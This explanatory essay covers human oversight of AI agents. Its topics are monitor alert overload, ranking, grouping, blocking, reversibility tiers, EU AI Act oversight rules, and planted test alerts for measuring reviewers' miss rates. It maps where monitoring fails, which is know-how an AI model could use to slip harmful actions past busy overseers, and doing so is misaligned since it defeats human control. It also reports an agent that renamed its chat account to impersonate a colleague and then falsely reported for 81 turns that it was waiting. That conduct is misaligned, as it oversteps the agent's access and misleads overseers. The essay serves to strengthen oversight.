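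The overseer's queue can matter even if she doesn't tire. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when review capacity is limited, the downside of handing over a case depends on the current state of the system. An alert with a 1% chance of being actionable may be worth sending to an idle overseer but not to one with 20 alerts waiting. The same paper describes work by Alves and colleagues (2024), who used estimates of each expert's errors to divide cases among experts with separate workload limits.

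In a simple version, the monitor would raise its threshold whenever more than ten alerts are waiting. But a harmful action would then be less likely to reach the overseer during a busy hour, which may be when something has gone wrong with many agents at once.

### Other ways to catch more

A stricter threshold isn't the only way to improve on 1.2 catches a day. The estimates below use the same invented overseer.

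| Change | Loss it mainly reduces | Main cost | Caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the 200 alerts and read from the top | Unread | Nobody reads the lowest-ranked alerts | 2.1 |
| Group duplicates into 100 items | Unread | One wrong verdict covers a whole group | 2.3 |
| Hire a second person to share the 200 | Unread | Four more hours of reading | 2.0 |
| Have a second person also read the same 60 | Misjudged | Three more hours, and more needless actions | 3.0 |
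| Block the top 20 and read the next 40 | Misjudged, or unread by the deadline | 18 harmless actions blocked | 2.9 |
| Ask only about actions that are hard to undo | Unread | Harm from actions wrongly thought reversible | Not estimated |

**Ranking** lets her start with the most suspicious alerts without anyone setting a threshold in advance, but it is only as good as the monitor's scores. Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a ranking by the number of alerts analysts can handle in a day, and comparing it with a plain sort by severity. That is the right test for an overseer who reads 120 alerts, because a ranking that is good over the whole list may still put an actionable alert in 150th place. New alerts also keep arriving, so a moderately suspicious one from the morning may be outranked by later ones until its deadline has passed.

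**Grouping** does slightly better than a stricter threshold in the example because it discards no actionable alerts. The estimate assumes that half of the 200 alerts are harmless duplicates and that a group takes no longer to read than a single alert. But software can group alerts that only look alike. If it put every "drop table" alarm in one group, it would hide a real database attack among false alarms triggered by furniture orders. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 main studies in their survey had tested AI screening in working security centres. Research on combining related alerts into a single incident relied especially heavily on public test data and simulations.

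More staff would let the organisation read all 200 alerts, but each person would still misjudge about half of the actionable ones. A second person would help more by reading the same 60 alerts as the first, with either able to act. Together they would spend six hours and catch 3.0 harmful actions, if their errors were independent. They would also take about 5 needless actions a day instead of 2.5. Roughly half of the improvement comes from acting more readily, since one reader who lowered her threshold enough to take 5 needless actions would catch 2.6. Two people with the same training will probably overlook some of the same things, and so catch fewer than 3.0.

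*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that an organisation set a limit on the rate of escalations in advance. If escalations exceeded the limit, the organisation would either narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Narrowing the agent's permissions seems better, because it should reduce the number of escalations. A second approver doubles the reading when staff have the least time for it.

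**Automatic blocking** takes no reading time and can be more accurate than a hurried person, as Anthropic's classifier was in the company's experiment, where it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. In the running example, the 20 most suspicious actions include 2 harmful ones. Blocking all 20 stops both, and the overseer catches another 0.9 among the next 40. Each of the 18 wrong blocks delays an agent by only a few seconds if it finds another way to finish its task, but may waste a night's work if the agent gives up.

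*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to combine blocking with review. Fixed rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules are based on how much damage an action could do and whether it can be undone. Rules that are too coarse block safe work, and rules that are too fine are a burden to maintain.

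### Tiers by reversibility

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common version of this idea with three tiers. The agent searches the web or reads files without asking, notifies the user when it saves a draft email, and waits for approval before doing anything irreversible, expensive or high-risk. Microsoft similarly told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

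Tiers save the overseer's time for harm that nobody can repair afterwards, but she can't review every irreversible action. If 0.8% of the agents' actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, the agents would take 800 such actions a day, more than six times as many as she can read. The top tier therefore needs a further test, such as whether the monitor flags the action as suspicious or how much damage it could do.

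It is also easy to overestimate what can be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question through the company's chat. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone could have changed the name back, but nobody did. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the name, because the account belonged to a separate system.

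Wang and colleagues used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Most of these runs were failed attempts to answer test questions, so the figures don't measure how often real damage is reversible. They do suggest that the option of rolling back is a weak reason to skip review unless someone has tested the rollback, including on the outside systems the agent can change.

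*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that the tiers could also adapt to the user, so that the agent stops asking about web searches if she always approves them. This is reasonable for web searches, but with riskier actions the agent would treat careless approval as evidence that they are safe. Software that learned from the clicks of Anthropic's testers would have stopped asking about clearly dangerous commands.

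### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) sets no limit on how many alerts a person may receive from a "high-risk" AI system. It requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

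The only number in the article applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

A regulator could still argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively if they receive 200 alerts a day and have time for only 120. The European Commission's *Article 26* strengthens that argument somewhat, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers "the necessary support" as well as training and authority. Neither article mentions reading time or staffing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) suggests that checks could range from simple checklists to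 expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist would probably not reveal that an overseer is overloaded, though it would easily confirm that there is a stop button.

These rules will not apply to many overseers of AI agents. The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of education and medicine, so an agent that only writes a company's software would usually not count as high-risk.

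Article 14's requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

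## Measuring misses and forgetting with test alerts

The estimate that the overseer would catch 2.2 harmful actions a day from 60 alerts uses invented figures for her sensitivity and criterion. An organisation can measure its own overseer's miss rate, but not from ordinary logs, because nobody knows which dismissed alerts were actionable. Later incidents reveal some misses, though only when somebody notices the harm and traces it to an alert.

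A test alert avoids this problem because its writer knows the right answer. Airport software projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, and US clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents only the tester knows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI companies. Testers would plant flaws in agents' work, such as a security hole hidden in a code change, and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on AI companies' own reviewers.

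### Making and placing test alerts

Past incidents and near misses are good sources of test alerts, once someone has changed the names, dates and files. If the tester runs the monitor over the altered log, any alert it produces will have its usual wording and severity score. This method also tests the monitor, which may not flag the harmful action, whereas placing a finished alert in the queue tests only the overseer.

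The overseer shouldn't be able to recognise a test by its format. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, standard tests for forensic analysts differ from real cases in packaging and paperwork, and analysts know they are being tested, which may inflate their accuracy. Houston's forensic laboratory therefore studied how evidence reaches each section before it introduced disguised test cases (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Airports haven't fully solved the problem, as some of the weapons projected into X-ray images of baggage look unrealistic (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A simple check is to show a colleague 20 real alerts and 20 test alerts and ask which are which. If the colleague gets far more than half right, the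 tests are too easy to recognise.

Test alerts should also vary in difficulty, since an overseer who spots every deleted database may still miss subtler harm. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, included a task in which an agent had to total a customer's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code handled refunds wrongly, but a participant who tested it only on cancelled charges would have missed the error.

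Her answer to a test alert should have no real effect. The software must intercept it so that "approve" runs no command and "stop" kills no working agent. She may also phone an engineer or wake the on-call team, so a coordinator with a list of current tests must be available to call off the response. With four tests a day, half of the actionable alerts she receives would be tests, and she might stop hurrying. She should treat every alert as real until the coordinator tells her otherwise.

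Collecting 30 tests takes about eight working days at four a day and six weeks at one a day. Small review teams would have to wait longer or accept a larger share of tests. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agents' work a week, so if one in ten were a test, reaching 30 would also take six weeks. The tests should arrive at random times and in varying numbers, because a reviewer who expects four a day may relax after finding the fourth.

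### Scoring unread, misjudged and forgotten alerts

For each test alert, the coordinator records when the recipient opened it, what she decided, and when she finished the necessary action. An alert still unopened at the deadline counts as unread, and one she opened and dismissed counts as misjudged. If she decided correctly but didn't act in time, the alert provisionally counts as forgotten, and the coordinator should ask her why, because she may have remembered but been too busy.

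When a reviewer acts on an alert matters as much as when they open it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Measuring only until the review began would have given a response time of 18 minutes.

Forgetting is the hardest of the three to test. Most tests end when she presses "stop", and if the software then reveals the test, she has nothing left to remember. Some tests therefore need an action she can't take immediately. For example, an alert might concern a password whose owner is away until two o'clock. The owner knows about the test, doesn't mention the password, and notes whether she asks about it. The coordinator waits until after the deadline to tell her it was a test. This measures her prospective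 memory during her usual work.

### What 30 test alerts can establish

If a person misses none of 30 test alerts, their miss rate is probably below about 10%. Someone who missed 10% of actionable alerts would catch 30 in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). When there are no misses, 3 divided by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on the miss rate.

If a reviewer misses 6 of 30 test alerts, the best estimate of her miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 37%. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many tests. With 24 misses in 120, it would run from 14% to 28%.

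The estimates for each kind of miss are less certain because fewer alerts reach the later steps. The table uses invented results close to what the running example predicts at 200 alerts a day, and assumes that every correct decision required a later action.

| Step | Test alerts that reached it | Lost there | Share lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 30 | 12 unread | 40% | 25% to 58% |
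| Judging | 18 | 9 misjudged | 50% | 29% to 71% |
| Carrying out | 9 | 1 forgotten | 11% | 2% to 43% |
| All steps | 30 | 22 missed | 73% | 56% to 86% |

These results would justify giving her more time or fewer alerts, but they provide almost no evidence about her memory. The organisation would need about 100 test alerts for 30 to reach the last step.

Her responses to ordinary alerts help explain the ones she misjudges. When she misjudges half of the actionable alerts she reads, her criterion equals her sensitivity in signal detection terms. If she also acts on 3% of harmless alerts, both are about 1.9, so she can tell harmless and actionable alerts apart fairly well but is reluctant to act. If she acts on 16% of harmless alerts, both are about 1, and she needs better information or training more than encouragement to act.

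The intervals assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely. They are too narrow if all six misses concern the same kind of alert, or if the organisation pools tests from several people, one of whom misses nearly everything. *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted its statistics because the same participants appeared in the data repeatedly. The organisation also learns little about an overseer's colleagues from thirty tests of her alone.

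### Comparing shifts and loads

Suppose the 30 tests were split evenly between the first and second halves of her shift, and she missed 2 of 15 in the first half and 4 of 15 in the second. The difference between these miss rates, 13% and 27%, could easily be due to chance, because the intervals run from 4% to 38% and from 11% to 52%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 20% in the first half of the shift to 40% in the second, the organisation needs about 80 tests in each half. At four tests a day, that takes 40 working days. Comparing light and heavy days also requires about 80 tests for each. The same 160 tests can serve both comparisons if the coordinator balances them, with 40 in each combination of shift half and load. But 40 would be too few to show whether late hours are worse on heavy days than on light ones.

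Real alerts may be harder on heavy days because something has gone wrong, but the coordinator can draw test alerts at random from one pool, so that their difficulty is the same on average in every group. She should group unread tests by when they arrived and misjudged tests by when the overseer opened them, since an alert that arrives at noon may not be opened until four. A test that arrives just before the shift ends also needs a deadline that allows for the next shift, or every late test will look like a miss.

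### How test alerts change what they measure

Four test alerts a day raise prevalence from 4 in 200 (2%) to 8 in 204 (about 4%), which should itself reduce misses. If she notices the change and shifts her criterion half as far as would be ideal if both kinds of error mattered equally, she will misjudge 42% of the actionable alerts she reads instead of 49%, and act on 3.6% of the harmless ones instead of 2.4%. The 42% applies while the tests continue, and her miss rate will probably drift back up if the organisation stops them after two weeks.

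An overseer who knows she is being tested may also be more careful. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects, once on camera and once off. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, they missed 30.7% of the tools on camera and 33.4% off it. Across all the prevalence levels tested, the reduction in misses was barely statistically significant, and it occurred because volunteers were more willing to report a tool when on camera. This bias is small compared with the uncertainty in a miss rate estimated from 30 tests. Telling overseers that tests exist, but not when they will come, seems a reasonable compromise between surprise and fairness.

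Planted targets can improve detection much more than a camera does. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for letters on a screen. In the first, 10% of 250 displays contained a T among shapes resembling an L. The researchers then mixed in 50 "probe" displays that all contained a T, which raised the share of displays with a target to 25%. After each probe, they showed the student where the T was. Students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

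The benefit depended on what the probes contained. When students searched for both a T and an O but every probe contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests this happened because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that most probes contained, not because they inspected more items. An overseer whose tests are mostly about leaked passwords might also start looking for passwords first. Her measured miss rate would then be lower than her true miss rate for harmful deletions, so the tests need to cover the kinds of harm that matter most.

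The fourth experiment compared probes with and without feedback. In ordinary displays, students found about 74% of targets when the block included probes and 69% when it did not, and the improvement did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it did better overall. But only the block with probes included feedback, and the group's advantage was not reliably larger there, so its members may already have been better searchers.

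*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* is less encouraging about planted targets. It compared two ways of using the same amount of screening time. In one, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went on "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. Searchers knew about the catch trials and received feedback on them. They probably found more of the real targets than the pairs did, but they also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from images without them.

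Becker and colleagues compared people with and without probes, while the screening study compared catch trials with a second reader. That is a tougher comparison, so catch trials could still be better than a single reader working without them. The screening study also had only seven pairs of initial searchers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

The tasks differed too. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks straight at it, so people can search more eagerly without making many mistakes. The screening study's first experiment also used these letters and gave weak evidence of better sensitivity. In its second experiment, the targets were fuzzy discs that looked much like the background, and false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity because their students made so few false alarms.

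Alerts about agents are probably more like the fuzzy discs, since harmless and harmful actions can look alike even to a careful reader. Test alerts should therefore make the overseer more willing to act, but also somewhat more likely to act needlessly. The effect of four tests a day should be much smaller than in either study, because targets were far more common than 4% in both.

### Re-reading dismissed alerts

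The alternative is to have someone re-read a random sample of the alerts the overseer dismissed. This uses real alerts, doesn't change prevalence, and can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to test. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging past cases with ample time and comparing the verdicts with what overseers catch under their normal load.

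*Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes the calculation. A Manchester hospital retested a sample of women three months after a negative result and scaled up the number of positives it found. For alerts:

wrongly dismissed = alerts dismissed × (errors found / alerts re-read)

share misjudged = wrongly dismissed / (wrongly dismissed + correctly acted on)

At 200 alerts a day, the overseer in the running example reads 120 and dismisses about 116. Roughly 1 in 100 of those dismissals is wrong. Over 20 days she dismisses 2,320 alerts and correctly acts on 24. If a second reader checks 600 of the dismissed alerts and finds 6 errors, the estimate is that she wrongly dismissed 23 alerts (2,320 × 6/600), or 49% of the actionable alerts she read. The interval for that percentage runs from about 26% to 68%, nearly as wide as the interval from the 18 test alerts that reached the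 judging step.

Those 600 readings would take 30 hours at three minutes each, or 100 hours at ten. A second reader who spends only three minutes on each would probably miss many of the same things. He must also confirm every error he finds, because if he wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts, about half of the "errors" will be his own mistakes.

Finding errors takes more re-reading as the overseer improves. If she misjudged only 10% of the actionable alerts she read, about 1 in 490 dismissals would be wrong, and finding six errors would mean re-reading some 2,900 alerts. Errors can be even rarer. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, an audit of Polish cervical screening, identified 613 potential false negatives, or 2.1 per 10,000 negative results, so a random check would have needed to cover nearly 5,000 slides to find one. But a tiny error rate among dismissals can still mean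 a large miss rate. The audit counted only 1,306 true positives, so the potential misses made up about a third of the two groups combined.

The auditors mixed the suspect slides with randomly chosen ones so the experts who re-examined them wouldn't know which had preceded cancer. They couldn't obtain many slides from the laboratories. An organisation that plans to re-read dismissed alerts should keep the logs those alerts were based on.

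Estimating a miss rate takes less work with test alerts than with a second reader who re-reads the alerts the first reader dismissed, but re-reading is a better way to check whether the tests resemble real problems. The second reader can save time by sampling more heavily from the alerts with the highest severity scores, provided he corrects for this when calculating the miss rate. Re-reading can't detect forgetting, because an alert the first reader judged correctly and then forgot isn't among those she dismissed. To detect forgetting, someone has to check whether the actions she promised took place.

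### Signs that the load is too high

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load and tracking several measurements, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item and the share of planted errors caught. If the load exceeds the limit, they suggest slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Most of the measurements take less work than test alerts, but each can mislead on its own.

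| Measurement | Suggests too high a load if | Can mislead because |
|---|---|---|
| Test alerts missed | The share rises on heavy days or late in a shift | Easy or recognisable tests keep it low |
| Age of the oldest unread alert | It grows from one day to the next | Someone who approves everything has no queue |
| Time spent per alert | It falls when the queue is long | Practice and familiar alerts also shorten it |
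| Promised actions past their deadline | The number grows | She may forget to record a promise |

A lengthening queue is the most urgent of these signs in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reviewers who handle 50 flags a week would need almost two years to clear a surge of 5,000, although they expect that staff could speed up in a crisis.

When most requests are harmless, a high approval rate is not by itself a sign that the reviewer is overloaded. A change in the rate is worth investigating, but new agents or a new monitor threshold could cause it as well as overload.

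A month without known incidents is weak evidence too. With 60 alerts a day, the overseer in the running example misjudges about 27 actionable alerts in 20 working days. If 1 in 50 of those leads to harm that somebody notices, more than half of months will have no known incidents.
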